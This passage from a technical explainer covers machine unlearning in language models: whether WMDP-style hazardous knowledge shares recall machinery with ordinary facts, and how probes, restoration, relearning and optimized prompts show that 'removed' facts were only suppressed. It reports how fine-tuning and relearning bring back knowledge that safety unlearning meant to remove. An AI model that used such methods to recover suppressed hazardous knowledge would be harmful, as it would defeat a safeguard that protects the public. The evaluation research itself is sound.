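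If models store the facts from their original training in the same way, a single attention layer can contain both shared retrieval machinery and stored content. A developer who disabled the whole layer to remove one film's cast would also remove the matrices that find the casts of all other films.

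## Do dangerous facts use the same machinery as harmless ones?

The experiments so far used harmless facts about capital cities, chief executives, film casts and invented animals. Developers who want to remove dangerous knowledge usually assume that models recall dangerous facts through the same stages, using some of the same attention heads and neurons. There is a good argument for this assumption, but researchers have hardly tested it directly.

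### The case for shared machinery

The argument starts with how a model learns facts. During pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, the model predicts each next token in a huge body of text, and training reduces the loss

loss = −log p(next token)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If the text contains "Mountain A consists of granite", the loss at the last word depends only on the probability of "granite". It would be the same number if the rock of Mountain A were a dangerous secret. Nothing in the formula depends on what a reader could do with the fact, so training creates no pressure to store dangerous facts separately or to retrieve them by a separate route.

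Most dangerous facts also involve ordinary relations. Phrases such as "consists of", "is caused by" and "is found in" apply to both hazardous and harmless subjects. The relation neurons that Liu and colleagues found in Llama-2 also mattered for subjects that were not used to find them, so they would probably matter for a dangerous subject too. When the subject comes first in a sentence, its enrichment cannot depend on whether the question that follows is dangerous.

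The broad pattern of recall also holds across quite different kinds of statement. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, traced how models judge seven kinds of true and false statement, including which country a city is in, which of two numbers is larger, and what a Spanish word means in English. The same three positions mattered for every kind: the subject, the object (the attribute in the statement) and the last token. Comparing two numbers hardly requires a stored fact, though, so part of the pattern may come from judging statements rather than from recalling facts.

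The argument that dangerous and harmless facts share machinery is stronger for the stages of retrieval than for the particular parts of the model that carry them out. Dangerous knowledge is mostly specialist knowledge, which appears less often in training text, and both Liu and colleagues and Merullo and colleagues found that rarer facts are easier to damage. A dangerous fact may therefore depend more on narrowly used weights than a famous one does, but so may an obscure harmless fact.

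### What researchers have measured

No published study appears to have traced the three stages of recall for dangerous facts or for the safer facts that researchers use in their place. The claim that dangerous facts use the same machinery is an inference from studies of encyclopedic facts.

The usual stand-ins for dangerous facts come from WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that Nathaniel Li and colleagues published in 2024. People with dangerous expertise would tend to know the answers, but the answers are not meant to be dangerous in themselves.

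In *CLUE*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) made the closest direct measurement, using Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. They searched for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that reproduces the model's output, for the WMDP questions on biology, for those on computer security, and for each of four harmless tasks. They then used a logic solver to label each component "keep" or "change", so that the changes would break the WMDP circuit and leave the harmless one intact. Some components had no consistent label because both circuits needed them. The table gives the computer security results as shares of all the model's components.

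| Harmless task | Needed only for WMDP | Needed for both |
|---|---|---|
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 15.7% | 32.3% |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | 3.7% | 44.2% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 5.0% | 43.1% |
| Evaluating logical expressions | 3.9% | 44.1% |

Between 67 and 92 percent of the components that would have to change to remove the WMDP knowledge were also needed for the harmless task. Chen and colleagues also tried to preserve up to ten harmless tasks at once. The more tasks they preserved, the less WMDP knowledge they could remove. They attribute this to the growing number of shared components.

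This overlap is large, but it is weak evidence about fact recall. None of the four harmless tasks is a recall task, so the shared components may do general language processing. Each component is a whole MLP or one matrix of an attention head, although Chen and colleagues call them "neurons", so two tasks can share an MLP and still use different neurons inside it. The biology figures also differ from the computer security figures by less than 0.2 percentage points, which suggests that the circuits reflect the form of the questions more than their subject. A better test would compare WMDP questions with harmless biology questions of the same form and similar rarity.

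Such matching would matter because harmless facts already differ among themselves. Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, used TOFU, a benchmark of invented author profiles that researchers teach to a model and then try to remove. They identified the facts that were easiest and hardest to remove and traced a circuit for each group in the original model. The easy facts relied on short paths in the early and middle layers, and the hard ones on longer paths that reached closer to the output. They then gave every fact a difficulty score

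difficulty = (1 − e) / ((1 − e) + (1 − h))

where e and h measure how similar the fact's circuit is to the easy and the hard circuit. A fact with e = 0.8 and h = 0.6 scores 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or about 0.33, which puts it nearer the easy end.

The score predicted how well removal worked. When Cheng and colleagues replaced the standard forget set with high-scoring facts, a measure of forgetting, averaged over four unlearning methods, fell from 57.8 to 43.7 out of 100. With low-scoring facts, it rose to 61.1. All of these facts were invented and harmless, so even if a dangerous fact took a deeper path than a harmless one such as the capital of France, that alone would not show that the danger contributed to the difference.

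### What a WMDP score measures

Much of the work on removing dangerous knowledge relies on the WMDP benchmark. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes the biology part, which has 1,273 questions with four options each, as a test of factual knowledge related to biological risk. The questions do not directly measure whether a model could help someone cause harm, which may also require skills such as using tools and interpreting images.

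Most of the recall experiments described earlier required a model to produce the attribute, whereas a multiple-choice test only requires it to pick the attribute out, and the wording of the options can give the answer away. Suppose the question is what Mountain A consists of, and the options are "sand", "salt", "chalk" and "granite, which formed slowly at depth before erosion exposed it". Someone who knows nothing about the mountain would do well to choose the longest option. Always choosing the longest option gets 46 percent of the biology questions right, compared with 25 percent for random guessing.

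To find WMDP questions that could be guessed from their answer options, O'Brien and colleagues showed three language models the options without the questions. Each model chose correctly between 50 and 55 percent of the time, and all three were right on the same 405 questions. If their successes had been unrelated, the overlap would have been about 180, so the models were probably using the same cues. One of them, Llama 3.3, has a reported knowledge cutoff before WMDP's release, so it is unlikely to have memorized the answers. The team removed the 405 questions and kept the other 868 as a more robust test. A model they had trained scored 73 percent on the removed questions and 43 percent on the remaining ones.

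Still, the 405 questions partly depend on knowledge. A model that knows geology could spot the only true statement among four without seeing the question. O'Brien and colleagues trained a comparison model on text from which they had filtered most of the relevant biology, and it scored 24 points lower on the 405 questions but only about 9 points lower on the other 868.

They also built a version without visible options. The model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question, corrected for length. This is closer to the recall experiments. It covers 1,076 questions, because the other 197 make sense only when the options are visible, for example when one option is "all of the above". If an unlearning method lowers a model's score on the standard test, the model may have lost facts, or it may only have become worse at using the options. Comparing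 the versions helps distinguish these possibilities.

### Procedures and reasoning

Writing out a procedure takes more than recalling a list of facts. To write an invented recipe for a blue pottery glaze, a model needs to know the ingredients and amounts, put the steps in order, and adjust them if the kiln runs cold. Each detail might go through the three stages of recall, but the recipe as a whole has no single subject, relation and attribute, and the model writes each step based on the previous ones. If a developer removed the model's knowledge of one ingredient, the model might still work it out from the others.

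Fine-tuning experiments by Feng and colleagues showed that questions that chain facts together can also draw on different storage. WMDP offers limited help here because, although its biology categories cover historical, technical and tacit knowledge, multiple-choice questions can test know-how only by asking the model to recognise a statement.

A May 2026 paper by Turani, Parraga and colleagues, *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, suggests that this difference affects removal. Its method suppresses knowledge without changing the weights. It stores directions computed from the texts to forget. When a question resembles those texts, it rotates the residual stream at one chosen layer away from the matching directions. For TOFU's invented authors, the researchers applied the rotation about a quarter of the way up the model. They explain this placement by proposing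 that models encode facts about particular people and things early, which fits with subject enrichment.

For WMDP's computer security questions, Turani and colleagues used Zephyr-7B and selected the layer and rotation strength again. Accuracy fell from 43.1 percent to 26.5 percent, close to random guessing, while the score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell by less than one point. They report that the choice of layer mattered more here than on TOFU, which they attribute to WMDP testing higher-level reasoning instead of retrieval of memorized associations.

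The layer also mattered on TOFU, so the difference is one of degree. In a Llama model with about 1 billion weights, a weak rotation in layers 1 to 4 scored between 0.52 and 0.67 on a combined measure of forgetting and retained ability, compared with 0.13 to 0.39 in layers 9 to 14. The cause of the difference is also uncertain. Models learn about TOFU's fictional authors through brief fine-tuning, whereas Zephyr picked up its security knowledge throughout training, so either the model or the way it learned could account for the difference. O'Brien and colleagues describe the biology questions as factual, but both descriptions could be right, since they concern different parts of WMDP.

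### Toxic language

Developers also try to remove behaviour, such as producing toxic language. If "harmful" were a single category inside a model, a method that removes dangerous knowledge should remove toxic language too. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) tested this on four open models with 7 to 8 billion weights in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*.

Their method for dangerous knowledge adapts RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced with WMDP. It trains the model so that its residual stream vectors on dangerous text point in a random direction, while its vectors on ordinary text keep their original direction. For a vector h and a random direction u, the part of the loss that drives forgetting is

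1 − cos(h, u)

which reaches zero when h points exactly along u. Applied to toxic text, this objective reduced toxicity by only 2 to 3 percent.

Atil and colleagues then designed a different objective for toxicity. At each of nine layers, they found a direction d that separates toxic from non-toxic text, and trained the model to reduce

(h₁ · d₁)² + (h₂ · d₂)² + … + (h₉ · d₉)²

This sum is zero when no layer's vector has any component along its toxicity direction. Each layer had its own direction because, in Llama-3.1-8B, the directions for most pairs of layers had a cosine similarity below 0.5, so a direction found at one layer did not closely match those at the others. Toxicity fell by 6 to 24 percent.

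The comparison is good evidence that one removal objective does not suit every kind of harmful output. It is weaker evidence about where models store dangerous knowledge, because Atil and colleagues analysed the layers only for toxicity and relied on earlier studies of ordinary facts for knowledge. With their objective for dangerous knowledge, a score combining forgetting with retained ability rose on three of the four models but dropped to zero on Llama-3.1-8B.

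### Refusal and recall

Pretraining does not mark facts as dangerous, but in post-training, developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. If post-training changed how models store facts, dangerous facts might come to use separate machinery.

To find where a model stores a fact, Du and colleagues paired a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", with a false one that differed only in the subject, such as "The city of Seattle is in France". As the model processed the false statement, they replaced the residual stream vector at one layer and position with the corresponding vector from the true statement, and measured how far this shifted the model's answer from "false" towards "true". Repeating this for every layer and position showed where the knowledge mattered.

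In Llama-3.1-8B, the maps for the base model and the fully post-trained model were almost the same, with correlations of at least 0.98 on all seven sets of statements, including one drawn from facts in the post-training data. These correlations somewhat overstate the match, because Du and colleagues set the lower half of each map's range to zero before comparing, and on two sets at least one location still differed by half the scale. Post-training also seems to have added something new, because vectors from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model but the reverse often failed.

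The results for refusal were different. Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each model by subtracting its average vector on harmless requests from its average vector on harmful ones. The directions of the base and post-trained models had little in common. The post-trained Llama refused none of the harmless test requests. Adding its own refusal direction made it refuse all of them, but adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8 percent.

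Refusal training therefore seems to change whether a model answers, but not where it stores the facts. A chat model that declines a dangerous question may still store the answer where the base model did. This too is an inference for dangerous facts, because Du and colleagues traced only harmless ones.

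## How can one tell whether a fact is gone or only out of reach?

The two edited mountain models gave identical replies, although only one of them still contained the granite fact. To tell such models apart, researchers first need a definition of "gone". Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, count a fact as gone if the weights would have come out the same, apart from chance variation in training, had the fact been different. In symbols,

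I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ is the weights after training, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Suppose Mountain A had been basalt. Neuron A's value would then have been (0, 0, 0, 1) instead of (0, 0, 1, 0). If the developer sets that value to zero, the weights are the same in both cases, and the rock type is gone. If the developer only stops the head from attending to Mountain A, the weights still differ between the two cases. Nobody retrains a large model with one fact altered to check this, so researchers rely on five indirect tests. An unlearned model passes a test if the test does not recover the fact.

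### Asking in another format

The easiest test is to ask again in other words, in another language, or as a multiple-choice question. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applied RMU to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that accepts images. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 75 to 4.5 percent when a picture showed the subject of the question, but only from 80 to 74 percent when the question named the subject in text.

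If a model still answers questions about a fact after an attempt to remove it, that is strong evidence that the content survives, because the model must have got the answers from somewhere. A model's failure to answer shows only that it failed in the formats that the experimenter tried.

The answers can also come from the prompt, if a computer search has optimized it to raise the model's score. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, estimated how much information such a prompt can carry. Answering 55 percent of about 1,300 four-option questions takes roughly 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits, and a prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 holds about 100 × 15 = 1,500 bits. They also found that an optimized prompt raised a small Llama model's score on the WMDP biology questions from 39.9 to 53.8 percent, although nobody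 had removed anything from that model. Plain rewordings of the questions carry far less information, so they give clearer evidence of what the model still stores.

### Reading the answer with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict the answer from a model's residual stream. If the probe works on facts outside its training set, the model still computes the answer internally, whatever it outputs. In the mountain model with the altered head, the vector for Mountain A is still (1, 0, 1, 0) after the MLP, so a probe that has learned from other mountains that the third number means granite would find the fact.

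Suppose the developer sets neuron A's key to zero instead. The coefficient is then always zero, so granite never enters the residual stream and the probe finds nothing. But the value (0, 0, 1, 0) is still in the weights. Passing the probe test therefore shows only that the model does not compute the answer for that prompt, not that the weights no longer hold it. Deeb and Roger point to RMU as a real case. Probes do poorly on RMU models, yet other researchers have used hand-written prompts to recover the knowledge that RMU was meant to remove.

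### Putting back one component's original state

Researchers can also copy one component's original weights or outputs back into the unlearned model and repeat the question. If they restore the head in the mountain model, the model answers "granite" again, which shows that neuron A still held the fact.

But if the developer had erased neuron A's value, restoring neuron A would also bring "granite" back, because the experimenter would have put the fact back in. A returning answer is evidence of suppression only if the restored component does not hold the fact itself. This is hard to guarantee in a real model, since Nief and colleagues found particular names in the output matrices of attention layers. If the answer does not return, the fact may still be stored, because the edit may have changed several components that all need restoring together.

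Restoration scores also need a baseline. *Suppression or Deletion*, a study of image classifiers, found high restoration for most of 12 unlearning methods, but also for models retrained from a pretrained checkpoint. General visual features inherited from pretraining were enough to give the retrained models high scores.

### Inspecting the value vectors

The ConceptVectors test examines the weights directly. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for MLP value vectors that promote the vocabulary of one concept. One such vector promotes "Harry", "wand" and "magic". The researchers scored the 352,256 value vectors in each of two models, Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B, against the vocabulary and discarded 30 percent in every layer. GPT-4 then rated how clearly each remaining vector's top 200 tokens pointed to one concept, and the researchers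 checked the best candidates by hand.

They then added random noise to each candidate vector and kept only those for which the model's answers about the associated concept changed substantially while its answers about five other concepts stayed similar. This left 285 vectors, 105 in Llama and 180 in OLMo.

Hong and colleagues test an unlearning method by comparing a vector's top tokens before and after unlearning. The table gives some of their Llama results, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common with the original model) to 1 (identical). Gradient difference trains the model to predict the forget set badly and the retain set well. MEMIT overwrites facts by editing four MLP layers.

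| Method | Vector's top tokens | Answers about the concept | Answers about other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| RMU | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| MEMIT | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Damaging the vector itself | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.97 |

Gradient difference and RMU changed the answers greatly but left the vectors almost unchanged, which is good evidence of suppression. The coefficients also suggest suppression. On questions about ten of the concepts, the average coefficient of the matching vector was 2.50 in the original Llama model and 2.14 after gradient difference, and most prompts designed to get around unlearning raised the coefficient again.

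The last row shows why passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. With its concept vector destroyed, the model still gave fairly similar answers about the concept, so other weights must hold part of the knowledge. Hong and colleagues call changing the vector necessary but not sufficient for unlearning. Their test covers only MLPs, although attention heads also store facts, and only concepts that have a clear vector of their own, which rare knowledge may lack.

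### The relearning test

In the relearning test, the experimenter retrains the unlearned model on some of the removed facts and tests it on the others. Suppose a model has learned randomly assigned rock types for five mountains. Each mountain has its own neuron, and all five share one extraction head. A developer removes all five facts, and an experimenter then retrains the model on four of them and tests it on the fifth.

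| What the developer changed | What retraining on four mountains does | Fifth mountain |
|---|---|---|
| The head no longer copies rock types | Repairs the head | Returns |
| All five values are zero | Writes four new values | Stays lost |
| All five keys are zero | Repairs four keys | Stays out of reach |

One test is to retrain the model on some of the removed facts and check whether the others return. For example, if a developer removed facts about which rock each of five mountains is made of, a tester could retrain the model on four of them and ask it about the fifth. If the developer damaged the attention head that retrieves all five facts, training can reduce the loss on the four by repairing that head, which can also restore the fifth. If the developer erased the stored values instead, the head still works, but nothing about the other four mountains reveals the fifth one's rock, so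 the model can only guess.

A returning fact is therefore evidence that the content was still in the weights. A fact that stays lost is weaker evidence of erasure, because the developer may have hidden each fact separately, as with the five keys. Deeb and Roger expect the test to miss facts that a method hides in separate parts of the model, such as different layers.

This version of the test comes from their own experiments, mostly on Llama 3 8B. They used four sets of facts: the years of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, a reduced version of WMDP, and randomly generated birth years for invented people. They divided each set into five groups of 157 facts, retrained on four groups (628 facts) and tested on the fifth. They unlearned the facts as plain text but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, so that the result would not depend on one format.

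They tried RMU, training on random incorrect answers, and gradient difference, which minimizes

loss = −(loss on the forget set) + α × (loss on the retain set)

where α sets how strongly training protects the retain set. For the main results, they chose settings that lowered accuracy on the retain set by at most 5 percent. They measured the outcome as

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

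with both accuracies taken on the held-out facts. If the original model scored 80 percent and the unlearned one 72 percent, the recovery rate would be 90 percent. A model that has lost everything still gets 25 percent of four-option questions right by guessing, so the rate never falls to zero.

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with every method. On the historical dates, retraining still brought back most of the removed facts when Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25 percent, so the need to protect other abilities does not explain the high recovery. They chose the learning rate and training length that worked best on the held-out facts, which raises the scores a little.

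They also ran the test on a model that they knew still contained the facts. They taught the invented birth years to the first half of the layers, froze those layers, and applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 35 percent, while it stayed at 82 percent for other birth years of the same kind. Retraining brought accuracy on the forget set back to 83 percent, so the test can detect stored facts even when unlearning has suppressed them quite selectively.

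### Why some facts bring back others

In *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, Xu and Chen (2025) studied mathematically why fine-tuning on some facts makes other stored facts available. Their model has one attention layer and one MLP. It is pretrained on each common fact in K of R phrasings with the same meaning, such as "was born in" and "comes from". It is then fine-tuned on n of these facts, written as questions in a format not used in pretraining.

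The fine-tuning update has two parts. One links the question format to the phrasings that the model already knows, and its size is proportional to 1/R. The other strengthens the individual facts in the training set, and its size is proportional to 1/n. When n is much larger than R, the model mostly learns the link, which every stored fact can use. Xu and Chen prove that, under their assumptions and with enough training facts, the error rate on facts outside the fine-tuning set is at most

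R × exp(−nK² / 2R²)

With 10 phrasings, 2 used per fact, and 500 training facts, this is 10 × exp(−10), or about 0.0005. With 100 training facts it is 10 × exp(−2), or about 1.4, so there is no guarantee. When n × K is too small compared with R, the theory allows facts to stay stored but out of reach.

The theory fits the relearning test well, though it is not about unlearning. If an unlearning method cuts the link between questions and stored facts, retraining on some questions should restore it for the rest. The theory also suggests that a method may pass the test because the experimenter retrained on too few facts, or on facts with too little variety. The proof assumes a much simpler network than a real language model. In support of the theory, Xu and Chen trained GPT-2 on films and their directors and found that accuracy on unseen facts rose with both the number of training facts and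 the number of phrasings.

### Recovery through unrelated training

Removed knowledge can return even when retraining includes none of it. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, February 2026) showed this with networks small enough to inspect weight by weight. Each two-layer network learned to recognise when a logical formula was true. The formula had several clauses, such as "x₁ and x₂ and x₃ and x₄", and was true if any clause was. The researchers treated each clause as one piece of knowledge, erased one or two, and trained the network further on the others.

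The experiment compared three ways of erasing a clause from a network. Gradient ascent trains the network to do worse on the clause. The task-vector method trains a copy to do better on the clause, then changes the original weights in the opposite direction. Distillation trains a fresh network to imitate the old one on everything except the clause. For formulas whose clauses shared no variables, the table gives the share of runs in which the network again recognised at least 80 percent of the erased clause's examples within 60 training steps.

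| Method | Retrained on the erased clause | Retrained only on other clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 100% | 46% |
| Task vector | 100% | 83% |
| Distillation | 100% | 0% |

Gradient ascent and the task-vector method left the weights almost the same as before erasure, while distillation produced weights that had nothing in common with the old ones. When clauses shared variables, recovery through unrelated training rose to 83 percent for gradient ascent and 100 percent for task vectors.

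Kodama and colleagues then checked whether the weights had drifted at random or moved back towards their original values. They calculated the share of each change that lay along the line between the erased and the original weights. A random change would average about 0.3 to 0.4 for clauses of this size, but with task vectors the share was 0.96 or more after unrelated training. The other clauses seem to pull the weights back towards the arrangement that once worked for all of them.

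This makes the relearning test harder to interpret. A fact that returns was still in the weights in some form, but its return does not prove that the developer had damaged only the shared retrieval machinery, because a slight weakening of the stored content would also be easy to undo. The networks are tiny, however, and Kodama and colleagues leave open how far the result applies to large models.

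Fine-tuning on unrelated material can raise an unlearned model's score on the subject it was meant to forget. *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports fine-tuning six unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B on school mathematics problems. An RMU version rose from 28 to 69.5 percent on the WMDP biology questions, close to the original model's 73 percent, while its MMLU score fell slightly. A gradient-difference version rose from 26 to 54 percent, but its MMLU score also rose, from 25 to 55 percent. Unlearning had badly damaged that model, and the mathematics training probably repaired its general ability to answer questions. Relearning results should therefore be reported with a score for general ability, such as MMLU.

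When retraining revives facts that were removed from a model, the format of the retraining questions can matter more than their subject. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) removed facts about ten of TOFU's invented authors from a Llama 2 model and tested whether it could still give their full names. Retraining on other facts about the same authors did little, but retraining on name questions about different authors, in the same format, revived far more of the lost names. These results suggest that unlearning had partly disabled the model's response to a type of question, and that the new examples restored it.

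### Facts that can be guessed from one another

The relearning test works only if the held-out facts cannot be inferred from the training facts. If Mountains A and B belong to the same range, retraining the model on A's rock type may also teach it B's. B's rock type would then reappear in the model's answers even if the developer had erased that fact.

To avoid this, Deeb and Roger removed near-duplicates and questions that test the same skill from WMDP, which cut its 3,260 biology and computer security questions to 785. In an early version of their birth-year data, a few names appeared twice with different years, and retraining brought back the removed facts. After they replaced the duplicates, most of the facts stayed lost with two of the three methods.

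Questions about invented facts can also give away their answers in less obvious ways. Feng, Xu and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about some of the invented authors in TOFU. Its accuracy improved significantly on questions about the other authors, whom it could not have known, so the questions must contain patterns that help a model guess.

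The remedy is to give the same retraining to a model that never learned the facts. Deeb and Roger did this for the birth years and reached at most 31 percent accuracy, close to guessing. If an unlearned model scored 60 percent, only the 29 points above this reference would be evidence of surviving content. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) makes the same comparison for models that store facts as links in a network, using a model retrained without the removed facts as the reference.

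### Facts inserted by fine-tuning

A reference is easy to get for invented facts, because the original model has never seen them. But these facts enter the model through fine-tuning, which may make them unusually easy to remove. After gradient difference or training on incorrect answers, the recovery rate was below 35 percent for the inserted birth years and at least 88 percent for facts from pretraining. After RMU, it was high for both. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse, though they tried only one set of inserted facts.

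Chew and colleagues found the same difference in models that accept images. They compared real faces and landmarks, which the models knew from pretraining, with invented ones that the models learned through fine-tuning. Under identical unlearning settings, knowledge of the invented ones collapsed within the first pass through the data, while knowledge of the real ones declined much more slowly.

The paper also gives a mathematical reason. A developer can always remove a fine-tuned fact without losing other knowledge by going back to the weights from before fine-tuning. For a pretrained fact, no such earlier model exists. Under the paper's assumptions, removing it means losing some other knowledge, and the minimum loss grows with the amount of forgetting required.

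Good results on TOFU or on invented birth years may therefore not carry over to dangerous facts, which models learn in pretraining. Deeb and Roger recommend testing on pretrained facts. An exact reference for those facts would be a model pretrained without them, but training one takes as much compute as the retraining that unlearning is supposed to avoid. The model that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered text comes close to such a reference for biology.

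## What happens when removal changes retrieval?

Many unlearned models still contain the facts that developers tried to remove. One explanation is that unlearning changes how a model retrieves a fact without changing the stored fact. In the model of the two mountains, suppose that the model names a rock only if its extraction head copies a number above 0.5, and that a developer wants it to forget that Mountain A is made of granite.

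The developer could switch off the extraction head. Nothing then reaches the last position, so the model cannot name the rock of either mountain. The developer could instead shrink neuron A's key from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0.1, 0, 0, 0). The coefficient for Mountain A then drops from 1 to 0.1, the MLP adds only (0, 0, 0.1, 0), and the head copies a number too small to produce an answer. Or the developer could set neuron A's value to zero, which deletes the association.

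| Change | Neuron A's value afterwards | Mountain A | Mountain B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the head | (0, 0, 1, 0) | No answer | No answer |
| Shrink neuron A's key | (0, 0, 1, 0) | No answer | basalt |
| Delete neuron A's value | (0, 0, 0, 0) | No answer | basalt |

Shrinking neuron A's key leads to the same replies as deleting its value, until later training or an experimenter multiplies the neuron's coefficient by ten. "Granite" then returns if only the key was shrunk, because the value still encodes the rock. If the value was deleted, the neuron adds nothing, whatever its coefficient.

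### Restoring an unlearned model part by part

Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) looked for this difference in Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*. For each model, they chose ten well-known concepts, such as Harry Potter or the Olympic Games, and trained the model to forget them using text of the kind it had learned them from. The training methods were gradient difference and direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour some replies over others. They then restored one type of component to its original state, in five neighbouring layers at a time, and measured how far the original answers returned.

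Their measure is

recovery score = 1 − D(restored) / D(unlearned)

where D is the mean squared difference between a model's next-token scores and those of the original model, averaged over the first 30 tokens of its answers about the concept. If unlearning pushed the scores away from the original by D = 4 and restoring a component brings D down to 0.8, the recovery score is 1 − 0.8/4 = 0.8. A score of 0 means that restoring the component did nothing, and a score of 1 means that the original scores returned exactly.

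| Restored component | Recovery score |
|---|---|
| MLP value vectors, in any layers | Below 0.001 |
| Attention outputs, in middle or late layers | Above 0.3 |
| MLP coefficients, in the last two or three layers | 0.8 or more |
| Coefficients and attention outputs together | Above 0.9 at the peak |

Restoring attention outputs also changes the inputs to the MLPs above them, and therefore those MLPs' coefficients. When Hong and colleagues blocked this indirect effect, restoring attention outputs recovered only about 0.08 in Llama and 0.2 in OLMo, while restoring the late coefficients still recovered 0.8 or more. They conclude that fine-tuning hides knowledge mainly by changing the coefficients in the last MLP layers, probably because this changes the output more quickly than rewriting the stored content.

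The score of 0.8 overstates how much knowledge the unlearned model kept. Coefficients in the last layers depend on everything the original model computed before them, including the answer it had already retrieved, so copying them may carry part of the answer into the unlearned model. Restoring the value vectors does not have this problem, and it changed almost nothing. This fits the ConceptVectors test, where gradient difference left the vectors' top tokens nearly identical. The two results are good evidence that this type of unlearning leaves the MLPs' stored content in place.

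More recent work suggests the same. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared each layer's vectors before and after unlearning in five languages. The vectors barely changed in the first two-thirds of the layers, though slightly more for Chinese, and diverged sharply only in later layers. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that unlearning mostly shifts the strongest directions of variation in a model's vectors, and that relearning restores these same directions most readily.

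### Damage to unrelated knowledge

If unlearning changes parts that many facts share, it should also damage answers about other subjects. Hong and colleagues tested this with four fine-tuning methods. After each round of training, they measured how much the wording of the model's answers overlapped with its original answers, both for the target concept and for 50 questions about other concepts. The more the overlap fell for the target, the more it fell for the other concepts. The measure counts shared word sequences, so rewording a correct answer also lowers it, and some of the decline may be harmless.

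An experiment in *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) explains why late layers are a bad place to make changes. The researchers trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on all of TOFU's invented authors and a second copy on 95 percent of them. They then asked the second copy about the authors it had not been trained on and, at one layer, replaced its vector at the last position with the first copy's vector. The second copy predicted 100 percent of the answer tokens correctly with the replacement and 61 percent without it, presumably because much of each answer is ordinary wording.

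The replacement would always work at the final layer, but it also worked at earlier layers, and the layer at which it began to work varied widely between tokens. The layers after that point came from a copy that had not been trained on the missing authors, so they could not have supplied the facts. They turn a finished vector into words regardless of which fact it contains, much as the extraction head does for both mountains.

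Kim and colleagues then measured how changing these layers affected the model's general ability. Gradient difference and two related methods scored between 0.80 and 0.88, compared with 0.94 for the copy that never learned the facts. When they applied the same three methods at the layer where each answer first became readable, leaving the later layers alone, all three scored about 0.94. This is strong evidence that most of the damage came from changes to shared late layers, although it rests on one run per method and on facts the model had learned through fine-tuning.

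### How ROME and MEMIT write a new fact

In knowledge editing, the developer calculates a change to the weights that makes the model give a different answer, instead of training the model until it stops giving the original one. Most researchers use editing to update outdated facts, but a developer could also use it to replace a dangerous answer with a harmless one.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (rank-one model editing), which changes a single MLP layer. Meng and colleagues chose the MLPs because of a noise-and-restore test on GPT-2 XL. Restoring MLP outputs at the subject's last token recovered up to 6.6 percentage points of the answer's probability, while restoring attention outputs there recovered 1.6.

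An MLP's second weight matrix, W, has the neurons' values as its columns. It multiplies the list of coefficients, k, so the layer's output for a subject is Wk. ROME treats W as a lookup table from coefficient lists to outputs, and it makes an edit in three steps:

1. It averages the coefficient list k at the subject's last token over 50 short texts that end with the subject.
2. It searches for an output v that would make the model give the new answer while changing as little as possible about what kind of thing the model takes the subject to be.
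3. It changes the matrix so that k now produces v:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes which coefficients tend to be active together. Including it keeps the change small for other subjects.

In the mountain model, the coefficient list for Mountain A is (1, 0) and the layer's output is (0, 0, 1, 0), which represents granite. Suppose the developer wants basalt instead, so v = (0, 0, 0, 1), and C is the identity matrix, which leaves k unchanged. The update adds (0, 0, −1, 1) to neuron A's value and nothing to neuron B's. Neuron A's value becomes (0, 0, 0, 1), which no longer contains granite.

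The result is different if a second layer also stores the fact and adds its own (0, 0, 1, 0) for Mountain A. Editing the first layer as before gives (1, 0, 1, 1), a tie between granite and basalt. To make "basalt" win, ROME would need a stronger output, such as (0, 0, 0, 3), which gives (1, 0, 1, 3). The model now answers "basalt", but the second layer still supplies granite, so weakening the edited value enough would bring back the old answer. Hochman and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in Llama and Qwen.

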